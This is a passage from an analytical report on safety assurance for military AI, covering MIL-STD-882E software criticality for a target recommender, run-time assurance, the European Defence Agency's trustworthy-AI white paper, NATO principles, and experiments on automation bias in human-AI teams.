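The index sets the *level of rigor*, which is the minimum analysis and testing the software must undergo. At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and conduct in-depth safety tests. Index 2 drops the analysis of code, and index 3 also drops the analysis of design. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires no safety work once engineers have confirmed that the software belongs at that index. *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), from the services' software safety authorities (JS-SSA), gives more detailed instructions.

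A system with an index of 1 is still permitted. If the project team leaves required work undone, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high for index 1, serious for 2, medium for 3 and low for 4. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or ask the authority to accept the risk.

### Classifying a target recommender

Suppose the drone-video software now recommends which vehicles to attack, in addition to drawing boxes. An operator approves or rejects each recommendation. A wrong approval could kill someone, so the severity is catastrophic and only the control category remains to be decided.

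In the first case, the operator checks the software's output independently. She has the full video, several minutes for each vehicle and reports from people who know the district. A second officer separately compares the location with a list of protected sites, and a third confirms the vehicle's identity from another sensor. This fits category 3, because the software supplies safety-critical information and several independent safeguards could catch its mistakes. The operator's check alone would probably not be enough for category 3. Category 3 with catastrophic severity gives index 2.

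If the same software makes recommendations every ten seconds and the officers have only a cropped image and a confidence score, nobody can realistically catch its mistakes. If the operator's approval is a formality, the software is effectively in category 1. An engineer might instead choose category 2, which covers displays that call for immediate action, because a person still approves each attack. Either category gives index 1.

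A supplier might argue for category 4 in both cases, since the software only informs the operator and nobody dies if she does nothing. The standard gives this argument some support, because its criticality table has an entry for category 4 and catastrophic harm. But category 4 covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard elsewhere limits to marginal or negligible harm.

| Assumption about the people | Category | Index | Analysis required, besides in-depth safety tests | Recorded risk if the work is incomplete |
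|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several people check independently | 3 | 2 | Requirements, architecture, design | Serious |
| Nobody has the time or information to check | 1 or 2 | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design, code | High |
| The software merely informs | 4 | 3 | Requirements, architecture | Medium |

The second assumption adds only code analysis to the work required under the first. This is a small response to the loss of every human check, and it focuses on the wrong part of the team, the software rather than the operator. If the operator has ten seconds per vehicle, she needs a slower queue and the full video, which a code review will not give her.

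Other parts of the standard could lead engineers to those remedies. Its definition of a system includes personnel, and the search for hazards must cover human interfaces and users' knowledge and skills. After fielding, the project must also consider changes in users and missions. This requirement might catch a decision to double the operator's workload, which may not trigger a new senior review under Directive 3000.09. But none of this is used to calculate the software's index.

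### Evidence that the operator checks

The choice between categories 3 and 1 depends on what happens inside the team. An assessor cannot settle it by examining the software or by checking that a person approved every attack.

The standard requires engineers to validate the effectiveness of every safeguard they select "through appropriate analysis, testing, demonstration, or inspection", and to document the result. If they list the operator's check as a safeguard, they have to show that the check works. The standard is more explicit on this point than JSP 936, and it seems to rule out the U.S. Army's untested assumption that Patriot crews would make up for the computer's mistakes.

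But a project may be able to satisfy the requirement with a written analysis and no test of the operator, and the standard sets no minimum share of errors she must catch. The software section also does not require engineers to test her before they choose a category. They could put the recommender in category 3 because a diagram shows several people between the software and the weapon.

An optional appendix makes this easier. It suggests rating a software defect that could contribute to a catastrophic or critical mishap by how many safeguards remain, from high risk with none to low risk with three. It counts "human actions" alongside interlocks (devices that block a dangerous action). An operator, a commander and a legal adviser could therefore bring the risk rating down to low.

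That is reasonable only if the three people check separately. If each misses one error in ten and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss one error in 1,000. But if the commander and the adviser rely entirely on the operator's report, all three will miss one in ten. The Patriot reports before the F/A-18 shoot-down had the same weakness.

A better test would insert false recommendations into a realistic session and count how many the operator rejects. If she rejects them all, the project needs 59 false recommendations to show with 95 per cent confidence that she misses fewer than 5 per cent, and 299 to show fewer than 1 per cent. These figures also depend on the session resembling real operations.

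The standard's example ranges show how many errors an operator would have to catch. Suppose that the recommender is wrong in 50 of every 1,000 cases and that every wrong approval kills someone. An operator who catches three in five errors lets 20 through, so the mishap is probable and the risk is high. To bring the risk down to serious, she would have to let through fewer than one error per 1,000 cases, which means catching more than 98 per cent of them. A project that relies on this should at least have measured whether people can do it.

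### Why learned software strains the method

The level-of-rigor tasks depend on tracing requirements to code. This is often impossible with machine learning, because a neural network's behaviour comes mostly from its training data and the numerical weights it learned from them. The recommender could mistake buses for troop carriers even if the code that runs the network had no flaws. Code analysis, the only task that index 1 adds to index 2, is therefore likely to reveal little about the recommender's worst mistakes.

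NAVAIR (2021), the U.S. Navy's aviation command, notes that an AI system, unlike traditional code, needs the right training as well as the right algorithm. The standard's 2012 text has no separate tasks for checking training data.

The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's advisory *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) warns aircraft projects that the usual testing and analysis "may be insufficient" for software that learns. Such designs typically fail to meet some of the Air Force's criteria for certifying that an aircraft is safe to fly. Project offices may therefore need a special architecture and their own tailored criteria, and should consult the Air Force's specialists early. The advisory does not specify what evidence would be enough.

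Testing learned software on thousands of examples gives engineers a measured error rate, which they often lack for other software. But that rate holds only while conditions resemble those in the test, as the example of the detector in dust showed.

One cautious alternative is to assume that the software will fail. The Pentagon's joint software safety handbook, as quoted in a presentation from the American defence industry association NDIA, applies this assumption to fault trees, which are diagrams showing how individual failures could combine into a mishap. A project must set the probability of a software error to 1 unless it has analysis to support a lower figure. For the recommender, this means treating every recommendation as wrong. The safety argument would then depend entirely on the operator and the other safeguards, and could still rest on careless assumptions about the people.

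### What newer guidance adds

The U.S. Army's Aviation and Missile Command has proposed a way to analyse people and software together. Its safety office considers current safety requirements "likely not adapted" to AI, according to *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024). The office expected to assess systems ranging from tools that help people make decisions to AI that acts by itself but can be overridden.

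Mutuel recommends adding *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) to the usual methods. Analysts begin with the losses that matter to commanders, crews, civilians and others. They then map who or what controls each part of the operation, and look for control actions that would be unsafe in a particular context. In the recommender's case, one such action is the operator's approval, which could be unsafe in several ways:

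- She withholds it, and a rocket launcher fires on friendly troops.
- She gives it for a civilian bus.
- She gives it two minutes late, after an enemy truck has parked beside a market.

STPA also covers cases where a continuous action, such as holding a laser on a target to guide a bomb, lasts too long or stops too soon.

The analysts next work out why each unsafe action might happen. The operator might approve the bus because the screen does not show how old the picture is, or because her commander praises fast approvals. Neither case requires equipment to fail, so the method suits accidents like the F/A-18 shoot-down, in which, according to Hawley, the launcher worked as designed.

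Mutuel reports that an analysis for the Army's future helicopters and the drones they launch found missing interfaces and produced new test cases. This evidence is useful but limited, because it does not show how many hazards the older methods would have found. The results also depend heavily on having the right specialists take part. Mutuel calls this kind of analysis one approach and "not a complete solution".

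In 2024 the command had also begun adapting its own software safety regulation to AI, including the criteria for how much control the software has. Jin and Kapusta (2025) proposed a broader, claims-based framework for assuring the Pentagon's AI. Such a framework, like the British safety case, requires a project to state its claims and support them with evidence. For example, a project could claim that "the operator rejects 98 per cent of false targets in dust", and reviewers could then ask for the test. The proposal does not bind anyone.

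The standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, may also change. By October 2024, a technical group had found 62 gaps in it, according to another presentation by DeLuca and Vega (2024). If the responsible council approved, the Air Force would prepare a new edition, 882F, and then plan 882G. The Pentagon's AI office has a place in the working group. OUSD(R&E), the Pentagon's research and engineering office, also lists a review of the joint software safety handbook. The Pentagon does not appear to have published 882F yet, so projects still use control categories from 2012.

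### Run-time assurance

A project can also use *run-time assurance* to limit the damage from software it cannot fully verify. An independent monitor checks the software's output during operation and blocks or changes anything unsafe.

Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible (use of) AI*, give the example of the F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision system, which repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would take in an emergency climb and compares it with a digital terrain map. When the system detects an imminent collision, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. The Air Force introduced the system in 2014, and by 2023 it had saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft.

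For the target recommender, a monitor could withhold any recommendation outside the area the commander has approved, or within a set distance of a listed hospital. This check would not depend on how the neural network reached its answer. Under the standard, the monitor is an engineered safeguard, which engineers should prefer to warnings or training. It might also help justify category 3, but only alongside other independent safeguards. Because people would rely on the monitor to prevent deaths, it would be safety-critical and need its own analysis and tests.

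The F-16 is an unusually favourable case because the terrain hardly changes, "too close to the ground" has a precise meaning, and a hard climb is usually the right response. Lyons and colleagues caution that ethical rules are much harder to encode. A monitor can measure the distance to a hospital, but to recognise that a truck belongs to a farmer, it would have to solve the same problem the recommender failed to solve. If it used the same video, it might make the same mistake. Improving the neural network would not fix errors caused by an out-of-date list of hospitals.

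Blocking an output can also be unsafe. Withholding a recommendation protects the people in a bus misidentified as a rocket launcher, but it exposes friendly troops if the vehicle is a rocket launcher. The Air Force's restriction on Patriot after the second shoot-down involved a similar trade-off.

People can also undo the protection. F-16 pilots can switch off the collision-avoidance system in case of false alarms, which is sensible because an unnecessary manoeuvre can be dangerous. An operator whose monitor blocks many genuine targets would have a similar reason to switch it off. An operator who has never seen the monitor fail might stop checking what it lets through. A project that counts both the monitor and the operator as safeguards therefore has to test them together.

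## The European Defence Agency's white paper on trustworthy AI

European military projects often use American standards such as MIL-STD-882E, and the European Union's law on AI gives them little help. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes stricter duties on riskier uses of AI, but it excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. If a company sold the same vehicle detector to an army and to a city for counting traffic, only the army's copy would be excluded.

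The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) is a white paper for ministries and companies whose military AI the EU AI Act does not cover. Military AI needs more than a copy of the civil rules because it works under different conditions. An enemy tries to change a weapon's operating conditions without warning, whereas regulators rarely change the conditions in which airliners fly and announce changes well in advance. Military data are scarce and often secret, which makes systems harder to train and explain, and allies that fight together have different laws.

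### Status and authorship

The agency helps EU governments cooperate on military research and equipment. A working group of volunteers wrote the paper after a September 2023 workshop with more than 200 participants. Of the 16 named authors, seven worked for the defence companies Airbus, Indra, MBDA and Thales, and three for the Italian and Romanian defence ministries. EU defence ministries reviewed the text before the agency published it on 9 May 2025.

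The group offers the paper as "food for thought" and states that it places no obligation on member states. The industry authors know where certification runs into difficulty, but they would also have to meet any standard based on the paper, which may have given them a reason to prefer flexible wording.

### What "trustworthy" means

According to the white paper, trustworthy military AI should operate predictably, securely and ethically in complex and changing conditions. The paper divides this into 45 properties, including accuracy, robustness, explainability and controllability. The ethics chapter uses "trustworthy" more narrowly, so a system can be trustworthy but unethical, like a credit-scoring program that works reliably but discriminates. A ministry that orders "trustworthy AI" would have to specify which meaning it intends.

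Calibrated trust differs from both meanings because it depends on the person as well as the system. An analyst can still rely too much on a detector that has all 45 properties.

### What the paper asks for in robustness

The paper defines robustness as the ability to keep performing as the developers intended "under any circumstances". No system could meet this literally, since the drone-video detector would have to work as well at midnight as at noon. The European Defence Agency's annex on trustworthiness properties is more practical. Under reliability, it lists five things to test, which might look like this for the detector:

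| What to test | Example for the detector |
|---|---|
| Performance on data like the training data | Clear summer footage |
| Performance on slightly different data | The same roads in light dust |
| Ability to recognise very different data | It flags snow as unfamiliar |
| Accuracy of its stated confidence | Boxes that score 90 per cent are right nine times in ten |
| Performance on inputs an enemy has altered | A tarpaulin painted to fool it |

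The third and fourth tests are especially useful for a human-AI team because they show whether the analyst gets a warning when she should check more closely, though not whether she notices it. The annex sets no pass mark for any of the five tests.

The annex recommends testing for degraded sensors by adding noise to the input and simulating conditions that are hard to find in real data. A tester could blur the detector's video or remove frames. Real military data are scarce, so ministries may have to rely heavily on artificial data. The group therefore also wants measures of how closely artificial data match conditions in the field.

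In the group's main example of enemy manipulation, the enemy covers a missile battery with vegetation overnight. The model aboard a fighter aircraft has learned to treat vegetation as background, so it may miss the battery the next day. The group proposes retraining the model before the next mission and putting it through a quick approval process, which authorities have yet to devise. The group also recommends testing updates in controlled conditions and then introducing them gradually, but that is hard to do in one night.

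Overnight retraining also affects the model's operators. They may have spent months learning when the old version fails, and the new one may fail in different situations. The agency's human factors annex recognises that operators need training as the AI changes, but an overnight update leaves almost no time for it.

Elsewhere in the paper, the group is much less worried about deception. It calls painting tanks pink to fool an AI "a very remote concern", because land vehicles still struggle to drive themselves across country without GPS. This argument is weak when applied to a vehicle detector, which does not have to drive and which an enemy already has reason to fool. Six subgroups drafted the paper in parallel, which may explain the inconsistency.

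To verify the model, engineers test it first on a development computer and again on the equipment that will run it, such as a drone's own processor. The second round is necessary because they may have to shrink the model to fit a small processor, and the smaller version may give different answers. They must also test the model together with the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Field trials and live exercises follow.

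The group expects run-time assurance, which monitors a system in service, to become more important as AI makes systems more autonomous. The monitor should also watch for unfamiliar conditions, and may raise an alert, switch to a back-up or limit what the system can do. The group lists two hard problems as research topics: when an autonomous system may take over a decision from its operator, and how operators can take part in the monitoring.

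### Civil and military standards

The group relies mostly on civil standards for AI, along with established military standards and methods from aviation. These are some of the main ones:

| Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Terms and concepts for AI |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Robustness of neural networks |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Managing the risks of AI |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI |
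| ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000 | Building ethical values into a design |
| ED-324/ARP6983, unfinished when the group wrote | Machine learning in aviation |
| MIL-STD-882E | Military system safety |
| NATO standardisation agreements | Shared technical requirements among allies |

Most of the AI standards apply to every industry and need adapting for defence, and many were unfinished. Most cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, but armed forces also want systems that learn by trial and error. The group found little on training with scarce data or on approving frequent updates.

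A less obvious gap lies between safety and mission success. The group associates safety with accidental hazards and treats an enemy's deliberate actions as a matter of survivability, which it counts as critical to the mission but not to safety. If an enemy tricked the detector into marking a bus as a troop carrier, the problem would not fit neatly into either category, because the cause is deliberate but the likely victims are civilians. A project that assigned the problem to its survivability engineers might never assess the danger to the bus.

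### The human factors chapter

Human factors specialists have an unusually large part in the white paper. Their chapter treats a military operation as a *socio-technical system*, in which people, equipment and rules affect each other. The system's seven levels, in ascending order, are the task, the individual, the team, the organisation, the national force, the wider group of allied forces and the law. A faster detector might improve performance of the task but overload the individual, so the organisation would have to recruit more analysts. The specialists therefore prefer the term "system error" to "human error", and Hawley's account of Patriot supports that choice.

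Designers often count on a person to step in when the technology fails. The chapter recommends modelling whether that person could cope when tired or bored, during a cyberattack, or after losing the link to the system. It also raises the question of whether faster decisions are necessarily better, and recommends that investment in training and evaluation match investment in technology.

Its list of 18 human factors requirements covers much of what passes between the members of a team:

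- The project defines who does what at every level of autonomy, including during changes from one level to another.
- The interface always shows clearly who has control.
- Operators train often enough, alone and in teams, to keep their skills.
- Qualified human factors specialists help design and test the system.
- The organisation has a *just culture*, in which people who make honest mistakes can expect fair treatment.

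The second of these resembles the rule on interfaces in Directive 3000.09.

The chapter proposes judging a team by whether its people and AI can understand (*observability*), predict and direct each other's behaviour. For the detector, an assessor could check whether the analyst knows why a box appeared, can predict where the next error will be, and can tell the software to ignore a certain field.

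These are sensible questions, but the group has not worked out how to score the answers. The properties annex defines observability more narrowly and lists its metrics as "None". Testing every team in every setting would take too long, so the chapter also calls for computer models that predict how teams will behave.

### A drone operator loses her link

The European Defence Agency's human factors annex applies these ideas to an invented scenario. A drone operator is helping her battalion defend a position against a larger force. She works several kilometres from the front and wears a head-mounted display. Her drone carries an explosive charge and can track a vehicle and steer itself into it. She is experienced at steering drones by hand, but this is only her third time using this kind of drone in the field. A teammate watches her video, looks out for enemy drones and receives pictures from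 a larger drone overhead.

| Moment | Information or authority that changes hands |
|---|---|
| The drone crosses friendly lines | None yet; she keeps the autonomous mode off because the AI cannot tell friend from foe |
| Enemy armoured vehicles approach | The teammate describes the situation, and the software starts tracking the vehicles |
| She chooses how to attack | The teammate reports that another operator lost the link while steering by hand |
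| She approves the attack | The teammate confirms that friendly troops are at a distance, and she authorises the drone to attack one vehicle |
| The video cuts out several hundred metres from the target | The drone takes over, and she can no longer see or stop it |
| The attack ends | The teammate sees from the other drone's video that the vehicle has stopped, and tells her |

If she steers by hand, jamming may cut the link. Autonomous mode can continue without the link, but the vehicles are moving fast and raising dust. If she waits, the signal may improve, but the target will be closer to her own troops.

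An assessor who looked only at the result would record one attack and one success. The annex also covers the other people involved, and comparing their situations reveals several risks.

The teammate has two duties that can conflict. The operator cannot easily see her surroundings, so she needs the teammate to warn her of enemy drones. When her video fails, she also needs the teammate to tell her what happened to her own drone. If an enemy drone appeared then, the teammate could not do both well. An assessor who measured each person's workload separately on a quiet day could easily miss this conflict.

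The annex lists lower workload as a benefit of the AI and higher workload as a drawback. These can both be true. The AI makes flying easier while the link works, but when the link fails, the operator has to work out what the drone is doing. Her commanders also have more to do then, because she and others ask them for information. An average over the whole mission would hide this peak, which comes just when the autonomous mode is most useful.

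Soldiers under the flight path cannot see that the autonomous mode is off and, according to the annex, will probably be uneasy about the drone. Civilians near the target are worse off, because although the annex lists them among those affected, the teammate in the story checks only the distance to friendly troops, and nobody checks for civilians. A reader following only the operator and her teammate might not notice this omission, because it causes neither of them any difficulty.

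The annex also raises the question of what the drone would do if it lost its target. It might look for the same vehicle again, or it might choose another, which would make it autonomous under the American directive. The log would show her approval the same way in either case.

The scenario is fictional, so it can show how a team might fail but not how often. Some of the benefits in the annex are also doubtful. One suggested benefit is that the system could attack only infrastructure and hold back if it detects human life. This is hard to reconcile with a drone that cannot tell friend from foe and whose target is a vehicle built to carry soldiers.

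According to the annex, regulation does not yet make clear who has authority at each level of autonomy or during changes between levels. The annex recommends that a person remain in control until it does, but the operator in its drone example has no control once the link fails. Its more realistic suggestion is a "human-before-the-loop" approach, in which commanders decide in advance what the drone should do after losing contact, such as continue, hover or destroy itself.

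### NATO's principles of responsible use

NATO's principles date from 2021, and the alliance reaffirmed them in its revised AI strategy of 2024. They cover the whole life of an AI system and serve as a baseline for NATO members, but do not override members' national or international obligations. The table matches each principle with the closest material in the agency's documents.

| NATO principle | Nearest match from the European Defence Agency |
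|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Compliance with the Geneva Conventions and human rights treaties |
| Responsibility and accountability | Clear accountability at every stage; for measures, the annex points to transparency |
| Explainability and traceability | How well an explanation answers set questions; logs and regular audits |
| Reliability | The five tests |
| Governability | Seven example measures |
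| Bias mitigation | Statistical methods |

NATO has a Data and AI Review Board to put the principles into practice. The board develops toolkits for responsible AI and helps member states use them. NATO has also promised to work with the bodies that write civil AI standards. The European Defence Agency's white paper describes the purpose of the toolkits but gives no tests or pass marks from them, so a supplier can learn little from it about what evidence would satisfy the alliance.

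The agency's annex of May 2025 suggests ways to measure *governability*, a NATO principle that requires appropriate interaction between people and machines, and the ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. Its measures include data quality, downtime, security incidents, response times and user satisfaction. None directly measures whether an operator can switch the system off in time. A tester could measure this by making the drone behave wrongly in repeated trials and counting how often the operator stops it before impact. The operator in the scenario would have scored zero after losing her link, even if she was satisfied with the system.

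The working group is sceptical of lists of principles, including NATO's. It says they are abstract, do not help when two values conflict, and leave out military concerns such as proportionality. It prefers *value-based engineering*, which starts with how a particular system will work and whom it will affect. The people involved then agree on the values at stake and turn each one into a technical function or a duty for the organisation. For the detector, protecting civilians might become a requirement to show the analyst the whole street as well as the cropped image of the vehicle.

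That would be much easier to test than a principle. But the group also wants a certified "value lead" to oversee the work, and certification depends partly on personal integrity, which is hard to examine. Although the group complains about lists, it recommends following the EU's seven ethical requirements and adds 45 properties of its own.

### How allies differ

NATO members share the six principles but have different national rules, and Britain and the United States are outside the EU.

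| Document | How it describes the human role | Force |
|---|---|---|
| British JSP 936 | Meaningful human control | Binds the ministry's staff |
| American Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Binds the department, for weapons only |
| NATO's principles | Appropriate human-machine interaction | Baseline for members |
| European Defence Agency's white paper | Meaningful human control, which it calls contentious | None |

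NATO's wording is broad enough for both the British and American positions, which probably makes agreement easier but leaves their difference unresolved. The white paper is less strict than its use of the British phrase suggests. It accepts that some urgent or dangerous operations may have no person in the loop, provided they have strict ethical guidelines and fail-safes.

These differences matter when allies share information. Suppose a British analyst marks a truck as a target and an American commander orders the attack. Both countries could follow NATO's principles, yet the commander might not know how long the analyst had to check the truck or whether the software had changed overnight. A common standard could require the analyst's report to include this information, but the six principles do not explicitly do so.

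### What a contractor could be held to

Neither the white paper nor NATO's principles are a binding product standard, so a contractor that ignored them would not automatically breach anything. Civil suppliers will have a clearer way to show compliance, because regulators will presume that a supplier following a European standard written for the AI Act meets the corresponding part of the law. This system is not yet complete. The group expected those standards to slip to late 2025, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

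A ministry can make parts of either document binding by writing them into a contract, but it would have to change the wording. In European standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and 17 of the white paper's 18 human factors "requirements" use "should". The other uses "will". The group acknowledges that it did not follow a formal process for defining requirements.

Some of the white paper's requirements would convert well into contract terms. The rule that the interface must show who has control could become a trial in which 20 operators identify the current mode correctly in at least 95 per cent of 400 checks, with some checks made just after the link fails. Robustness "under any circumstances" would make a poor contract term, because every failure would be a breach and sensible suppliers would refuse to sign. The contract would have to name the conditions, such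 as dust of a certain density, and the error rate allowed in each. It would also need its own scale of autonomy, since the paper's human factors chapter refers to levels 0 to 5 and its properties annex defines levels 1 to 5.

Contracts could not cover everything the white paper asks for. A supplier can build a clear interface and provide training, but only the armed forces can decide how many vehicles an analyst must check in an hour, whether she trains with her usual teammate, and how they treat her after a mistake. The white paper notes that military buyers usually take over risk and ownership formally from the supplier, because the use of force belongs to the state. If a ministry accepted the detector after testing only the software, it could struggle to blame the supplier for a weakness in how its own analysts use the detector.

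## Experiments on how people rely on AI in a team

A ministry can find out how its analysts use a detector only by testing them. Researchers have run such tests on members of the public and officer cadets, mostly with small, artificial tasks. In the simplest version, researchers give a person one piece of advice and record whether she changes her mind.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how people rely on AI in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Britain. The survey ran in 2022 and the journal article came out in 2024. Later work builds on the result.

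Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten real rounds, in each of which they could look at a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds. In most rounds an adviser then recommended an answer, and the participant could switch to it. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they said it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was correct.

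Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. How readily they followed the AI depended on how much they knew about AI. With other factors held constant, the predicted chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for people in the middle and 16 per cent for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. People who got every practice round right also switched less often on AI advice, 18 per cent of the time compared with more than 25 per cent for people who got none right.

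Switching to a correct answer is sensible, so switching is not the same as automation bias. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, hardly better than tossing a coin, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. Only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, which leaves few participants at the top of the knowledge scale. The researchers prepared the advice attributed to the "algorithm" themselves, without using an AI system, so the findings may not carry over to a language model that can explain its answer and argue for it.

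### The same test at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had been to university and were no older than 25.

The cadets were less prone to automation bias than members of the public. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for a cadet and 18.2 per cent for a member of the public, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap. The paper also gives rates of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, which are lower because they include rounds in which the AI was right.

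Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the matched public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of better calibrated trust. But the advice was correct or incorrect at random, so the two advisers were equally reliable and the cadets were responding to the description. Asking how well a tool has been tested is a good habit, but it could lead cadets to trust a poor detector if the supplier exaggerated its testing.

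The opposite error is *algorithm aversion*, rejecting a machine's advice when it should be followed. This can also cause deaths. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis system correctly identified the Iranian airliner that USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, but the crew rejected its answer. In the experiment, the rate of aversion was almost the same among cadets (44.4 per cent) and the public (45.1 per cent). The researchers conclude from this that reducing one error does not automatically reduce the other.

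Both aversion rates are probably too high. The researchers write that they kept only rounds in which the AI's advice contradicted the participant's first answer. Random advice would do that in about half of the cadets' easier rounds with AI advice, or roughly 260. But the cadets' percentages rest on 516 rounds, close to the total for easier rounds with advice. They therefore seem to include cadets who were right, received advice that matched their answer and kept it, which is not aversion. The finding on wrong advice still holds despite this problem. Cadets averaged 77 per cent in practice and the public 52 per cent, so wrong advice probably contradicted the cadets more often and gave them more chances to be misled.

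The reason the cadets did better is less clear. Military training is one possibility, but three years passed between the two surveys, and people had become more used to AI tools by 2025. The cadets were also mostly men and had volunteered for a little course credit. Their rate of automation bias is based on only 20 mistakes. The researchers caution that they cannot prove training was the cause, and suggest testing sergeants, older officers and people from other services.

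The design also leaves out errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. For the drone-video analyst, this would mean missing a rocket launcher because the detector drew no box around it. The analysis of bias covers only the easier rounds, because in the harder ones participants could not see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The harder rounds are more like the dust storm, where an analyst most needs to know when to doubt the detector.

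### Three months with an adviser

The aircraft experiments took minutes, but in *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets each worked with an adviser for three months in a realistic command-and-control simulation. A humanoid robot advised 41 of them and a person advised the other 21. Both kinds of adviser did the same work, such as gathering intelligence and validating targets.

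The cadets then faced an imagined war and chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. Their adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, which here meant sacrificing all the civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their choice, as did ten of the 21 with a human adviser. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, though more soldiers would die, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice changed it again. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their original choice.

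The robot was about as persuasive as the person, although the groups were small. Every group received advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers only because the researchers asked again. The scenario, which involved four to six million deaths, is also very different from a decision about one truck.

Still, the experiment raises a difficulty for measuring a team by its mistakes, because the cadets' dilemma had no correct answer, unlike the question of whether an aircraft is friendly. Many of the cadets' choices shifted with the adviser's most recent advice, so an assessor would need to compare choices before and after the advice to see the adviser's influence.

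### Understanding the robot and doing no better

Teamwork involves dividing tasks and helping each other as well as giving advice. To study this, van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams*, had 45 people search a simulated village for earthquake victims with a robot partner. They recruited some participants through the Netherlands Defence Academy.

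Each participant steered a rescue worker on a screen, and the robot followed programmed rules. Only the robot could detect when another earthquake was coming, and it would then shelter in a doorway, while only the participant knew that mud slowed them down and that a badly injured victim needed two carriers. Twenty-two participants had to learn about the robot by watching it. The other 23 also received messages if they did not react. The robot first explained what it was doing, then told the participant what to do. If that failed, headquarters asked the participant to think about why the robot was standing in a doorway.

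The messages improved people's understanding of earthquakes considerably, as their answers afterwards showed:

| What the participant understood | Watching only | Watching and messages |
|---|---|---|
| Where to stand when an earthquake is coming | 9 of 22 | 20 of 23 |
| How to tell that one is coming | 8 of 22 | 18 of 23 |
| When the warning cross appears on the rescue worker | 3 of 22 | 11 of 20 |

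With or without the messages, participants were about equally likely to notice that the robot did not know how to carry badly injured victims. They also reported similar trust in the robot and a similar sense of being a team. But the group with messages found the work more taxing, rating it 9.7 on a 20-point scale, compared with 6.6 for the group without them.

Better understanding did not lead to better team performance, which the researchers measured by outcomes such as victims saved and time taken. One possible reason is that participants found the task fairly simple and felt little time pressure, so a team could probably do well without understanding much. Another is that reading the messages took attention. A real benefit may also have gone undetected, because with groups of this size a standard test has a four-in-five chance of finding a difference only if it is large, about 0.85 standard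 deviations. But an earlier study with similar learning activities also improved understanding without improving results, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

*Improving Human-Robot Teamwork in Urban Search and Rescue Through Episodic Memory* (2026), an online study, gave a robot a stored memory of how one earlier team had worked together. Teams with this robot performed better in most rounds, and the benefit appeared before the participants had had much time to adapt. But victims suffered more harm on average. A sponsor would probably have approved the new robot based on overall performance, but might have sent it back based on harm. Both judgments would be made from outside the team, so choosing the external view does not settle which result counts.

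The review *Human–Autonomy Teaming* describes older drone experiments in which software filled one seat in a three-member crew of a pilot, a navigator and a sensor operator. These crews performed as well as human novices, but passed on less information without being asked. In a later experiment with the same set-up, the software was slower to respond to changes, and target processing tended to be slower than in all-human crews. The results are consistent with poor communication doing little harm until conditions change, but they are only suggestive because nobody followed the same crews from one experiment to the next.

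A 2026 review, *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reports that shared situation awareness and team performance are closely linked in emergency-response simulations, and that adding an AI teammate does not automatically improve results. This is compatible with the Dutch experiment, because good teams may tend to have better shared situation awareness even if improving one part of it does not necessarily improve a team's performance.

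### The U.S. Air Force's planning trials

The U.S. Air Force has tested AI on work much closer to combat. In 2025 it held a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, in which AI tools suggested options to the people who direct air battles. The published figures are striking, but they come from official announcements and press reports rather than a dataset others can reanalyse.

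In DASH 2, held in Las Vegas that summer, machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds and created 30 times more options than human-only teams, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. A summary on the Royal Australian Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* calls the AI's recommendations "comparably accurate".

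The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed* gives the best indication of how many recommendations were usable. In one case, adjusting a single algorithm "would have" raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. The tool achieved the 70 per cent, but the higher figure is an estimate that a new trial would have to confirm.

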